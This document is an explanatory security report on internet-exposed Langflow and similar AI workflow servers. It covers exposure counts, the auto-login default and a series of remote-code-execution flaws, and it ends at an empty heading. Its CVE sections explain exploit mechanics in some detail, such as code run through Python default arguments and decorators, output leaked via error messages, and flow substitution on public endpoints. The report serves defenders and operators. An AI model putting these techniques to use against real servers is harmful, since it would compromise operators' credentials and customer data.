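# Internet-exposed AI orchestration tools: how Langflow and similar servers are attacked and protected

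## What Langflow and similar tools do, and what makes a server an attack surface

AI orchestration tools connect AI models, data sources and other services into a workflow and run it. Langflow, one of the more popular tools, is an open-source Python framework in which users build AI applications by dragging boxes onto a screen and drawing lines between them. The workflow runs on a server that executes code and holds keys to the services the workflow uses. Many of these servers accept connections from anywhere on the internet, and attackers have been breaking into them since 2025.

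A Langflow workflow is called a flow, and each step in it is a component. One component takes in a chat message, another calls a language model, and another searches a set of documents. Every component has Python code behind it. According to Langflow's *Components overview*, a user can select a component in the visual editor, click "Code", and change that code in the browser. When a flow runs, according to an older overview of Langflow, the server treats the components as a graph, sorts them so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and executes them in that order, passing results along the connections.

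The builder of a finished flow can chat with it in the Playground, a test window inside the editor. Other programs can run the flow through the API, the set of requests that the server accepts from software. A website can embed it as a chat widget, and other AI agents can call it as a tool. The builder can also switch on a shareable Playground, a web page where outsiders can use that one flow without an API key, according to Langflow's *Test flows in the Playground*. Developers can therefore build flows and offer them to the public with the same program, which Langflow's *Quickstart* describes as both a development environment and a runtime.

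### From a small experiment to IBM

Langflow began at Logspace, a startup that the Brazilian engineer Rodrigo Nader co-founded in 2020. Logspace introduced the tool in February 2023, according to Verdantix's *IBM Acquires DataStax As Enterprise Data Moves Within Reach Of AI Everything*. DataStax, a database company, announced in April 2024 that it was buying Logspace, according to SiliconANGLE's *DataStax acquires Langflow for its low-code AI app development tools* (2024). Ten months later, IBM (2025) announced plans to buy DataStax, and DBTA's *IBM Officially Closes Acquisition of DataStax* reports that the purchase was completed. IBM now sells paid support for the open-source edition, offers a desktop version, and connects Langflow to its own automation product, watsonx Orchestrate.

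The project grew quickly under these owners. When it passed 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in August 2025, Nader (2025), in *100k stars on GitHub*, recalled that it had begun as "a small experiment". A year later, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity reported in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that it had 153,000 stars, 399 contributors and 9,900 copies of the code made by other developers. All three work at VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software. A star is only a bookmark, so these numbers measure interest, not the number of running servers.

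DataStax used to offer Langflow as a hosted service inside Astra, its cloud platform. It removed the service on April 9, 2026 and pointed customers to the open-source version, according to its *Astra DB Serverless release notes*. Customers who switch to running their own copy must configure logins, restrict network access and install updates themselves.

Several other tools are similar to Langflow. n8n, from a Berlin company of the same name, is a general automation tool for connecting business applications and, increasingly, AI models. Flowise is an open-source visual builder for chatbots and agents, much like Langflow but written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Dify is a platform for building and running language-model applications, with a visual workflow editor and tools for searching a company's documents.

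People rarely use such tools to build just a chatbot. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) collected 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. These contained 104,743 working steps, or about 17 per workflow, and usually connected the model to databases, messaging services and other outside tools. Companies' private workflows may differ from these public templates, but each outside service normally needs a credential, which the server must have.

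### A support flow

Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot that answers questions about orders. The shop's flow sends each customer's message to an outside provider's language model and lets the model search the company's order database. It then returns an answer, and posts a note to the support team's Slack channel when a person needs to step in. Langflow's introduction also uses a shop chatbot, and IBM's *What is LangFlow?* describes a customer-service bot that consults order histories.

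A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The shop's website sends this message to the Langflow server, together with the flow's ID and a key that permits the request. The server passes the message to the model, which responds with a request to look up the order. The server runs the query, which shows that the courier lost the parcel. It returns this result to the model, posts a note to Slack, and sends the model's reply back to the website.

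To do this, the server must accept requests from the website and run each component's Python code. It must connect over the internet to the model provider and Slack, and over the company's internal network to the database. It also reads and writes its own storage, where Langflow keeps flows, chat logs and saved credentials. An intruder who controls the server can do all of this without another exploit.

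The server also holds at least six secrets, meaning values that grant access to something:

| Secret | What the server uses it for | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API key | Calling the language model | Run models at the shop's expense |
| Database address with user name and password | Looking up orders | Read whatever that database account can read |
| Slack token | Posting notes to staff | Post messages that staff will trust |
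| Langflow API key | Checking requests from the website | Run flows with the rights of the key's creator |
| Administrator's password | Signing in to the editor | Change flows and the code inside them |
| Langflow's secret key | Encrypting saved keys and, in some set-ups, signing login sessions | Decrypt saved keys and, in those set-ups, forge a login |

Langflow encrypts the provider keys it saves, which protects them if someone steals only a copy of the database. But the running server has to decrypt a key to use it, so an attacker's code running inside that server can decrypt it too.

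According to Langflow's *Security* page, the program does not enforce isolation between users who share one process. If the shop's personnel department builds a flow on the same instance (one running copy of the tool), code that runs in either flow may reach the credentials of both.

### The attack surface and the vocabulary of flaws

An endpoint is an address on a server that accepts one kind of request. Langflow has endpoints for running flows, signing in, uploading files and managing users. The developers must decide who may use each one. According to Langflow's API guide, most of the API endpoints have required a key since version 1.5. An endpoint without such a check accepts requests from anyone who can connect to it.

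Users normally log in to the editor with a password. The server then gives the browser a token, a string of characters that the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who steals the token can act as that user until it expires. Langflow also has an auto-login setting, which gives every visitor an administrator's session without a password. According to Langflow's release notes, the official packages of version 1.13, released in October 2026, turn this setting off by default. Older installations may still have it on.

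A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send it input, plus the code that handles that input. The shop wants strangers to reach only the chat. But the same Langflow process also handles sign-ins, uploads and code edits, so opening the server's network port to the whole internet exposes those too. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* tells operators never to expose the port directly and to put a reverse proxy in front of it. This is a separate server that receives each request first and can require a login or block the request.

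The worst outcome of a flaw in that surface is usually remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on the server over the network. The attacker is then no longer limited to what the endpoints were meant to do, and can read the server's files and memory, use its network connections, and install programs that remain after the original flaw is fixed.

A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability. CVE-2025-3248, for instance, is a flaw in Langflow that let a stranger run code without logging in. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes the flaw, which Sunkavally's company, Horizon3, had already reported. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and this one has a score of 9.8. The score measures how easy an attack would be and what a successful one could do, not whether anyone has carried one out.

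CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), and added the Langflow flaw CVE-2025-3248 to it in May 2025. VulnCheck maintains a broader list. In August 2026, Reiter and colleagues counted twelve Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's list, six of which were also in CISA's catalog. Those six included the flaw with the lowest severity score of the twelve, 8.4, but not CVE-2026-0769, which scores 9.8. An operator who fixed only the flaws CISA listed, or only those with the highest scores, would have missed some that attackers were using.

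Some of this evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to record attacks. VulnCheck calls its decoys canaries, and those for Langflow are real, vulnerable copies of the program. Honeypots show in detail what attackers try and what they do once inside, but they cannot show how many real companies attackers have stolen from. Researchers deliberately leave the decoys open to attack, and many real servers are not open in this way.

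### Three conditions for a serious breach

A serious breach requires that the attacker can reach the server, that a flaw or an open login lets the attacker act on it, and that the server holds, or can connect to, something of value. A flaw with a high severity score is therefore not enough by itself to harm the shop.

With all three in place, an attacker can compromise the support flow in a few steps. The attacker finds the server on the internet, sends a request to a vulnerable endpoint, and runs code that collects the secrets. Sunkavally showed that a single request could obtain the administrator's name and password from an unpatched server, even with its login switched on. The attacker then signs in to the order database with the shop's own credentials and copies the customer records, sells the use of the model key, and posts a link to a fake login page in the staff's Slack channel. The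 model key keeps working even if the shop shuts down the server or deletes the saved copy from Langflow, because only the model provider that issued the key can cancel it.

The shop can remove reach by moving Langflow to its internal network and letting only its own web server connect to it. Customers notice no difference, because the web server relays their messages to the one endpoint that runs the flow. The flaw is still there, but strangers can no longer send requests to the vulnerable endpoint. The remaining risk comes from someone who already has access to the internal network, such as an employee or an intruder on another machine.

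Suppose instead that the shop leaves the server on the internet but installs the repaired version and requires a strong password. The attacker finds the server, tries the known flaw, and gets an error. The secrets are as valuable as before, but the attacker cannot get at them. This protection lasts until someone discovers another flaw or steals a working password, and the shop may not learn of either in time.

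Limiting the server's value to an intruder reduces the damage from a break-in but does not prevent one. Suppose the shop gives Langflow its own machine, a database account that can read only delivery dates, a model key with a low spending limit, and a Slack token that can post to a single channel. An intruder who runs code on that machine can read delivery dates, use the model up to the spending limit, and post misleading messages to that channel. To recover, the shop cancels the credentials and rebuilds the machine. Security workers call everything an attacker can reach from a compromised server its blast radius, and these restrictions keep it small.

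An attacker can still use the server without any of the shop's six secrets, because it has a processor and an internet connection, and some attackers want only those. On one of VulnCheck's canaries, Reiter and colleagues watched an intruder set up a program to mine cryptocurrency and then use the server to scan for other targets.

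## Why these servers can be reached from the internet

In June 2026, VulnCheck reported that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in Langflow's file upload, and news sites added that about 7,000 instances were on the public internet. Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* described the flaw as a way to run code on those 7,000 instances. The number came from a scan that recorded which servers answered. It did not show how many required a password, were still switched on, or ran version 1.9.0, which The Hacker News (2026) reported had fixed the flaw in April.

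### Reachable, open, vulnerable, compromised

An instance is reachable, or exposed, when any computer on the internet can connect to it, even if the connection leads only to a login page.

An exposed instance is also open if a stranger can use it without credentials. Any exposed Langflow server with auto-login switched on is open, so an attacker who finds one can use it without exploiting a vulnerability.

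A vulnerable version is a release with a known flaw. Whether a stranger can exploit that flaw on an exposed server often depends on how login is set up, so the same release could be open to attack on one server but not on another. VPN Central's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* points out that the severity score for CVE-2026-5027 is based on an attacker who already has an ordinary account. But Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, quoted by The Hacker News, explained that on a server with auto-login, a single request produces a valid session.

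An instance is compromised if an attacker has already run code on it or taken secrets from it. Installing the patched version does not undo this. If an attacker entered a server in May and its owner updated it in June, the server looks healthy to a scanner even if the attacker's program is still running.

### A server behind single sign-on, with one public webhook

With single sign-on, employees use one company account for many programs. Suppose the online shop puts a proxy in front of Langflow that checks this account before passing on any request. The shop also wants its courier's software to start a flow whenever a parcel goes missing. This is done through a webhook, an endpoint that starts a flow when another program sends it a message. The courier's software cannot sign in as an employee, so the shop lets requests to the webhook's address through the proxy without the account check.

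The server is now reachable at only one endpoint. Until version 1.13.2, an operator could turn off the API key check for webhooks, which let anyone who knew the address start the flow with any input they chose. Langflow now always requires an API key belonging to the flow's owner.

The proxy still blocks the editor and the file upload, so strangers cannot reach CVE-2026-5027 even if the shop runs a release that contains it. They could reach a flaw in the webhook endpoint or in a component that handles the courier's message. If the shop's exception let through every API address, it would expose far more than the webhook. A scanner would probably see the company's sign-on page and might never recognise Langflow behind it.

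### A copy on a laptop

A developer may run Langflow on a laptop and set it to accept connections only from that laptop. Scanners can't find this copy, but the developer's browser can connect to it, and the same browser loads pages from strangers' websites.

Browsers prevent a page on one site from reading another site's responses unless the other site permits it through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). Langflow's default CORS settings give every website this permission and let those websites' requests carry the user's login.

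IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-9103, in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. The auto-login endpoint gave any caller an administrator token that lasted 365 days. A page on an unrelated website could make a visitor's browser request a token, and the page could then read it. IBM rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and recommended upgrading to version 1.10.1, which fixes it.

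A private copy on a laptop was also at risk if auto-login was on, because the browser makes the request from inside the machine, though the bulletin does not mention laptops. An attacker could take control of the copy if its owner visited a malicious page, but could not reach the laptop directly and would have to use the token through the browser while the page was open. Counts of exposed servers would not include this copy. Attackers have also used CVE-2025-34291, which likewise involves requests from other websites.

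### Features meant for outsiders

Operators have good reasons to put Langflow on the internet. Reiter and colleagues name two features that encourage it: the shareable Playground and public access to a project's MCP server. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way for AI agents to find and call tools, and a Langflow project can use it to offer its flows as tools to agents elsewhere. Like webhooks, both features are of little use unless outsiders can connect.

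Langflow limits what a public link to a flow allows. A visitor can view and run that one flow, up to 20 times a minute from one address by default, but cannot edit it or change the settings of its components. The run normally has no access to the owner's saved credentials and files. These limits apply only to the public flow, so if the operator opened the whole port to make the link work, an attacker can get around them through a flaw in any other endpoint.

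Many operators put tools for AI agents on the internet without requiring a login. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, counted 12,520 MCP servers that accepted connections without credentials, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). The count includes many products besides Langflow and does not show how many of the servers offered anything sensitive.

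### Install guides and hosting

Many people run Langflow in Docker, which packs a program and everything it needs into a container. Outside computers can connect to a container only after the operator publishes one of its ports. The Docker Compose example in Langflow's authentication guide publishes port 7860 using the short form that makes Docker listen on all of the machine's network addresses.

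The guide's example file opens Langflow only to colleagues on the same network if it runs on an office computer behind a router, but to everyone if it runs on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall. A reader who copies the file to such a machine and skips the guide's warning about exposed ports will put the server on the open internet. Operators of n8n also commonly leave the service port exposed. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found no protective proxy in front of that port on 67% of exposed n8n servers.

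Cloud hosts such as Render and Hugging Face Spaces can also start Langflow from a ready-made template. The host gives each instance a web address so the customer can open it, and this address is often public. Censys does not count these instances separately.

### Trials that nobody owns

Another reason, according to Jim Sherlock, head of AI and security research at ProCircular, is that teams set up Langflow and similar tools throughout 2025 to try out ideas (The Stack, 2026). He said they put the servers on public addresses "because someone needed to demo a flow to a stakeholder", left the login settings as they were, and made nobody responsible for updates.

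Censys gives a similar explanation and calls the problem "shadow AI". A developer with an AI coding assistant can set up new software in an afternoon, often with permissive settings, and the employer may never learn that it is running. Sunkavally had warned in 2025 that one such forgotten server could be enough for a breach.

All three work for companies that sell help with this problem, and none of them surveyed the servers' owners. The age of the software gives their explanation some support. Hinton reports from Censys's data that the median exposed n8n server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the latest one. Servers without an owner would probably fall behind like this, but companies also put off updates to software they know they have.

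### How the auto-login default changed

Versions of Langflow before 0.5 had no login. Later versions added user accounts but kept the old behaviour as the default, under the name auto-login, according to Langflow's 2024 guide *Sign up and Sign in*. Auto-login is convenient for one person on a laptop but risky on a shared server.

Before version 1.5, a server with auto-login on also accepted API requests without a key. Version 1.5, released in mid-2025, required a key on such servers, but it also added a setting, on by default, that waived the requirement, according to Langflow's security policy from that time. In the current release, that setting is off by default. The key requirement alone still does little to keep strangers out while auto-login is on, because a visitor enters the editor as administrator and can create a key there.

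By July 2025, Langflow's *Authentication* guide advised operators to disable auto-login and put the server behind a proxy with its own login. Auto-login stayed on by default for more than a year while the developers advised against it.

Operators who followed the advice to turn off auto-login were not always safe. While auto-login was on, Langflow created an administrator account with a default name and password that anyone could look up. Langflow was supposed to remove this account when the operator turned auto-login off. Horizon3 found in *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* that in version 1.10.1 and earlier, the removal failed if the account had ever recorded a login, and auto-login recorded one in normal use. A stranger could then sign in with the default password, even though the operator would see a login page and assume the server was closed.

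According to Langflow's release notes, version 1.10 no longer creates or accepts that password, but Horizon3 lists 1.10.1 as affected. An operator who still runs one of these versions can check by trying the old password.

Langflow turned auto-login off by default only in version 1.13, released on October 22, 2026. With auto-login off, the program does not start until the operator has set an administrator's password.

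Many older installations will stay open after the update. If an operator set auto-login to "on" in a configuration file, that line overrides the new default. Langflow's upgrade guide also warns that switching auto-login off does not cancel sessions and keys the server has already issued. An attacker who collected one of the year-long tokens from an older version may therefore still be able to use it. The guide also says that the developers change the default in a commit used only for releases, which implies that copies of the development branch still have auto-login on.

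By default, a server with auto-login off also lets anyone register an account. The account does not work until an administrator activates it, but the operator can turn off this requirement, which lets anyone who registers use the server without approval.

### Did most exposed servers have a login?

In April 2025, Sunkavally wrote that most instances on the internet had authentication enabled, even though auto-login was still the default. People who deliberately put a server online may have read the guide and changed the setting, while those who kept the default may mostly have worked on their own machines. Sunkavally gave no figure and was writing about a few hundred servers. Many times more servers were exposed in 2026, and they may have been set up with less care.

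Censys could read the version numbers of 647 of the 1,156 Langflow servers it found, which it said is possible when a server does not restrict access to its API (*May 7 Advisory*, 2025). These 647 servers were not necessarily open, because a server can show its version number and still require a password for the editor.

Neither Censys nor VulnCheck reports what share of exposed Langflow servers let visitors in without a password, although that share would be a better measure of the danger than any total count of exposed servers. A scanner could measure it by requesting an auto-login session from every server, but this would mean signing in as administrator on thousands of other people's machines, which a company like Censys has good reason to avoid.

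### How scanners count Langflow

Censys tries to connect to every public IPv4 address, the most common kind of internet address. It records each server's response and compares it with stored patterns for known products. If the response looks like Langflow's web page, Censys labels the server as Langflow, but the label shows little more than that the server is reachable.

Censys sent a separate request to an endpoint that returns the server's version number and compared that number with the affected releases. In May 2025, five weeks after version 1.3.0 fixed CVE-2025-3248, Censys found 360 servers with a vulnerable version, 287 with a fixed version, and 509 that gave no version. The share of vulnerable servers could therefore have been anywhere from 31% to 75%.

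A version number can also mislead. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans the internet and notifies the owners of servers that look vulnerable. In its *CRITICAL: Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021), which it keeps up to date, it cautions that some of its checks rely only on a version or build date, so they can produce false alarms, and that the owner may have protected the server in some other way. For example, a check could flag a Langflow server for running an old version even though a proxy blocks the vulnerable endpoint.

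The published figures for Langflow measure several different things:

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 500 | Exposed instances in Censys's data, cited by Sunkavally |
| May 2025 | 1,156 | Exposed servers found by Censys, of which 360 had a version vulnerable to CVE-2025-3248 |
| June 2026 | About 7,000 | Results of a Censys query, reported by The Hacker News and others |
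| August 2026 | "Hundreds" | Hosts that Reiter and colleagues describe as both active and vulnerable |

VPN Central traces the figure of 7,000 instances to a Censys query mentioned in a post linked to VulnCheck, and adds that not every instance is vulnerable. Hexnode (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, notes that the figure includes historical scan results, so some instances may have gone offline before it was published.

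A newer scan suggests that the figure of 7,000 is at least plausible. In a preview of its yearly report, Censys (2026) said that the number of exposed Langflow instances grew by 169% over nine months, but gave no total. If the real count was close to 7,000 in the summer of 2026, it would have been about 2,600 the previous autumn. That is between the May 2025 count of 1,156 and the later 7,000, though the historical results could still have inflated the 7,000 considerably.

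VulnCheck's August count of hundreds included only servers that were running and vulnerable, and it used VulnCheck's own method, so the drop from 7,000 in June does not mean that operators took thousands of servers offline. VulnCheck did not publish an exact number or list the flaws it checked for. Dividing the August figure by the June figure would not give the share of servers that were vulnerable.

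Even Censys's own totals vary with what it counts and how it filters the data. The preview counted over 294,000 addresses with AI tools on them, while the full report counted 267,915 servers in July 2026, according to Hinton. One address can host several servers, as with the 12,520 MCP servers on 8,758 addresses. In August 2026, Censys also removed some hosts from its count of industrial control systems because they were probably not real control systems. The growth rates are similar, at about 61% in the preview and 63% in the full report, so Censys's trends are probably more reliable than its totals.

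Scans of this kind miss servers behind a firewall or VPN and servers with only the newer IPv6 addresses. As Sherlock pointed out, they can also miss trial servers that a developer runs for a few days. They may also count decoys such as VulnCheck's canaries, which from outside look like a company's poorly secured server.

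## When running users' code is a feature and when it is a vulnerability

The worst known flaws in Langflow let a stranger who can connect to a server run Python on it, which Langflow also lets its own users do. Langflow's security page describes the editor as a "code execution platform" and warns that code written in it has full access to the server process, its files and its network.

Some programs run other people's code in a sandbox, which Arize's *Sandboxes* defines as an isolated place where code can run but cannot read the host's files, take secrets or connect freely to the network. Langflow does not run its components in a sandbox.

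### Who may write the code

Running someone's code is a feature when the operator has agreed to let that person program the server, and a vulnerability when anyone else can do it. In the online shop, a developer who writes a component to tidy up parcel numbers is using Langflow as intended. If a customer's chat message makes the server run Python, that is a vulnerability, even if the same part of Langflow executes the code in both cases.

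It is harder to say whether running code is a feature or a vulnerability when the user has an ordinary account. Suppose the shop gives a marketing assistant a Langflow account to edit the chatbot's wording. Before version 1.13.2, the assistant could also use that account to run any Python code on the server, unless the operator had restricted custom code. Langflow's developers intended this, though the shop may not have. Sunkavally wondered in 2025 why Langflow distinguished administrators from regular users, since every user could run code.

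For the same reason, Sunkavally called four earlier records "questionable": CVE-2024-7297, CVE-2024-48061, CVE-2024-42835 and CVE-2024-37014. The attacks they described seemed to require a server with no login or an attacker who already had a password. In either case, the attacker could already run code through the editor. The wording of two records supports this reading. Corgea's *Langflow remote code execution vulnerability* describes CVE-2024-37014 as code execution "if untrusted users are able to reach" the endpoint for custom components. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1523* (2026) describes the problem as components running on the local machine "rather than in a sandbox", which is how Langflow works.

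Even so, VulnCheck added CVE-2024-37014 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 1, 2026. Reiter and colleagues do not describe the attacks, but auto-login most likely made them possible by letting anyone reach the custom component endpoint. Sunkavally's objection can still be correct about Langflow's code, but an operator who ignored the record because of it and had left auto-login on would have been exposed to a real attack.

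The severity scores reflect the same disagreement. Corgea lists CVE-2024-37014 at 8.8 and VulnCheck lists it at 9.8. For a flaw that gives full control of a server, CVSS typically yields 9.8 if the attacker needs no account and 8.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary one. IBM's August 2026 bulletin, *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution*, describes CVE-2026-8182 as letting anyone on the internet run code with two requests and no credentials, but scores it at 8.8, as a flaw that requires an account. Both descriptions would fit a server with auto-login on, if one request obtained a session and the other ran the code.

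### CVE-2025-3248: a check that ran the code

CVE-2025-3248 was a vulnerability by any definition, because it let attackers run code without logging in, even on servers that required a login. When a user edits a component, Langflow's editor can send the new code to an endpoint that checks it for mistakes before the user saves it. The developers had not required a login for this endpoint. This would have done little harm if the server had only read the code, but it also ran some of it.

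The server parsed the text, breaking it into separate statements, then picked out the function definitions and the imports, which load other Python modules. It tested each import by loading the module. An attacker could have abused this only by first placing a Python file in a folder where the server looks for modules, and Horizon3 found no way to do that.

To test a function definition, the server executed it. Executing a definition makes Python store the function's body for later without running it. Sunkavally's team tried defining functions with the same names as existing ones, hoping the server would call the replacements, but this failed too.

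However, Python evaluates some parts of a function definition immediately, including the default values of arguments. For example, a function that looks for late parcels might use today's date if the caller does not give one. Python works out that date when it executes the definition, and stores the result. A default value can be almost any expression, including one that runs an operating system command, and Python will evaluate it before anyone calls the function.

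Decorators can be exploited in the same way. A decorator is a line above a function that adds behaviour to it, and Python web programs often use one to add a login check. Python also evaluates this line when it executes the function definition. Sunkavally's exploit used a decorator, and another researcher soon published one that used a default value.

The endpoint existed to report errors, so an attacker could also see a command's output by deliberately raising an error with that output in its message. Sunkavally's single request for the administrator's password worked this way.

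Horizon3 reported the flaw on February 22, 2025, and Langflow released the fix in version 1.3.0 on March 31. The new version required a login on the endpoint but still executed the definitions. Sunkavally noted that a regular user could still exploit the flaw to gain an administrator's rights, but that this hardly mattered because the user could do the same through the editor, which is meant to run users' code.

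### CVE-2026-33017: a stranger's flow in place of the stored one

Requiring a login made sense for the code checker because only people who edit flows need it. But the endpoint behind the shareable Playground can't require one, because it has to work for visitors who have no account.

Aviral Srivastava, who reported CVE-2026-33017, explains in HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017* how comparing two endpoints revealed the flaw. One endpoint serves logged-in users in the editor, and the other serves visitors to public flows. Both build a flow by reading its list of components and creating each one from its code. Both also accepted an optional copy of an entire flow, which the server used instead of the saved one. This lets users in the editor try a change before saving it, but visitors to a public flow have no use for it.

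To attack the shop, someone would take the ID of a public flow from the link to its chat and send it to the public endpoint, along with a different flow containing their own Python. The server confirms that the ID belongs to a public flow, but then builds the flow in the request instead of the one the shop saved.

The attacker's code runs during the build, so the flow never has to start. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), the server executes both the definitions and the assignments in a component's code. An assignment computes a value and gives it a name, and computing the value can involve running a command.

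Srivastava tested the attack six times on version 1.7.3, and it worked every time. *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) describes the same flaw. Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, had locked the test flow so that nobody could modify it, but the attack still worked because it does not change the saved flow.

The attacker needed at least one public flow on the server. Where auto-login was on, the attacker could create one.

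Requiring a login for the public endpoint would have shut out the shop's customers along with the attackers, so Srivastava recommended that the endpoint stop accepting flows from callers and build only the version in the server's database. According to Vaghela, in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*, the patched versions execute only flow definitions held on the server. Visitors can still write what they want in the chat, but an attacker needs an account that can save flows to change the program that processes it.

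OSV's records give different fixed versions for what may be the same Langflow flaw. The record for CVE-2026-33017 lists 1.9.0, while *CVE-2026-48519* lists 1.9.2. According to Corgea's *Langflow*, the second CVE came from Ori Lahav, a researcher at Rubrik, who reported the same kind of attack on the same endpoint. Either the first fix left a gap or the two records describe one flaw with different version numbers. It is safer for operators running 1.9.0 or 1.9.1 to assume that the first fix left a gap.

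Srivastava blames the way Langflow's developers handled CVE-2025-3248. They added a login to one endpoint but did not check which others passed outside input to the same kind of code execution. Levin suggests that automated tools missed the flaw because standard scanners look for places where a program executes supplied text, and most of those places in Langflow are intentional. A useful search has to trace each one back to who can send the text.

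### CVE-2026-0770: checking code without running it

The code checker was still executing function definitions. The Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-reporting programme run by the security company Trend Micro, reported this to Langflow's developers on July 18, 2025. It published the advisory *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026) the following January, before any fix was available. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-0770.

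The developers finally removed the cause in version 1.10.1. According to Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution*, the server now compiles each function definition without executing it. Compiling translates the text into instructions that Python could run later. This reveals syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, but does not compute default values or apply decorators. The developers also added a test that submits a function whose default value would write a file and checks that the server does not run that code.

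The new check misses a few mistakes that the old one caught, such as a default value that refers to something undefined. But the endpoint would no longer run code from a function definition, even if a future change accidentally removed the login requirement.

Accounts of CVE-2026-0770 conflict on whether an attacker needed to log in. The Zero Day Initiative and Resecurity describe an attack without a login, and Vaghela adds that the auto-login setting made no difference. But version 1.3.0 had put the endpoint behind a login nine months before the advisory appeared. ProjectDiscovery's *Langflow < 1.3.0* (2026), a scanner's test for the flaw, applies the new CVE number only to versions before 1.3.0, which would make CVE-2026-0770 largely a second name for CVE-2025-3248. From version 1.3.0 onwards, strangers could probably reach the endpoint only if auto-login was on, as it was by default. Vaghela's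 statement fits the older versions but is hard to reconcile with the later ones.

The list of affected versions is also incomplete. Resecurity gives 1.7.3 as the last vulnerable version and 1.10.1 as the first fixed one, but does not classify the releases in between. If the change first appeared in 1.10.1, those releases still executed the definitions, and their operators should treat them as vulnerable.

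Langflow could stop the checker from executing code because checking never required it, but the part of the program that runs components has to execute code. On the same day in January, the Zero Day Initiative published *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns the function that evaluates a component's code. Its only advice to operators was to restrict who could interact with the product. In OSV's step-by-step account of CVE-2026-33017, execution passes through this same function. The developers cannot delete the function without also removing custom components, so they have to control every route to it.

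### Why one open route is enough

Langflow runs its users' code by design, and some of its endpoints have to be public. Any route from public input to the part that runs code therefore gives a stranger control of the whole server, as the three flaws suggest.

Langflow runs custom code by default, although operators can now turn it off.

Only some uses of Langflow require a public endpoint. The shop needs one if it sends customers a link to a shareable Playground or offers a flow to other companies' AI agents, but not if its own web server relays every customer's message over the internal network. The endpoint with CVE-2025-3248 never had to be public, so the product's purpose does not excuse that flaw as unavoidable.

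The conclusion also depends on the code running with the server's full permissions. If each component ran in a sandbox, a stranger might be able to run code without gaining access to the server's files and secrets.

If these conditions hold, a small mistake does unusually serious damage. A missing login check on a Langflow endpoint that builds flows exposes everything the server holds, including data unrelated to flows, whereas the same mistake on an ordinary shopping site's order history page exposes only order histories.

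Researchers have kept finding such routes, although the argument does not prove that any particular version has one. Another, CVE-2026-9198, affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a stranger could combine several API functions to execute code, and that CISA had added the flaw to its KEV catalog.

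### What a login can and cannot do

Requiring a login keeps strangers out of endpoints they have no reason to use. This fixed CVE-2025-3248 on servers with auto-login off, but it could not fix CVE-2026-33017. It also doesn't stop users who have accounts but should not be running code.

In version 1.13.2, Langflow began allowing only administrators to write component code by default, according to *Block custom components*. The change also applies to existing installations when they upgrade. Regular users can still use built-in components, except those designed to run code. If the shop installs this version, its marketing assistant can edit the chatbot's wording without being able to program the server.

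The same restriction had existed earlier as an option, but it had not worked properly. In August 2026, IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* (2026) described the flaw, CVE-2026-19298. The endpoint for creating components refused code from regular users, but the endpoint for building flows accepted a whole flow from the caller, including code in its components, without checking whether the caller was an administrator. The ability to build an unsaved flow had already caused CVE-2026-33017 on the public endpoint, and here it let regular users bypass the restriction on the private one. IBM fixed CVE-2026-19298 in version 1.11.3.

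### Filtering the code

Another approach is to inspect submitted code before running it. This is difficult in Python because a programmer can write the same action in many ways. Langflow scans the structure of some code, but a logged-in attacker could get past the scan, according to IBM's August 5 bulletin (CVE-2026-17632).

A filter can also ban whole components. Langflow tried to stop public flows from using components that execute code by checking for them against a list of forbidden ones. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), the list left out several AI agents that can write and run code, so a stranger could reach them through the public endpoint (CVE-2026-13448). The developers have to remember to update the list whenever they create a component of this kind.

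A list of approved code is safer than a list of banned code, because anything the developers forget stays blocked. Langflow has an optional mode that runs only trusted components. It recognised them by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code. The server compared only part of each hash, so an attacker could craft malicious code whose partial hash matched that of a trusted component (CVE-2026-9201). Comparing the whole hash would fix this, so the flaw is little reason to reject approved lists.

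An approved list also fails if the server doesn't check all the code it runs. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-9135* describes a component that kept generated Python in additional fields. Langflow checked only the main code field, so a logged-in user could hide code in the others and have the server run it later.

Finally, a filter has to finish before the code runs. Langflow's Agentic Assistant uses a language model to write components for the user. Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* argues that users would reasonably expect the server to treat the model's output as untrusted text while checking it. Instead, the server executed the output as part of the check, the same mistake that caused CVE-2025-3248. According to IBM, it did so before the user had approved the component (CVE-2026-9196).

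### Where a sandbox would help

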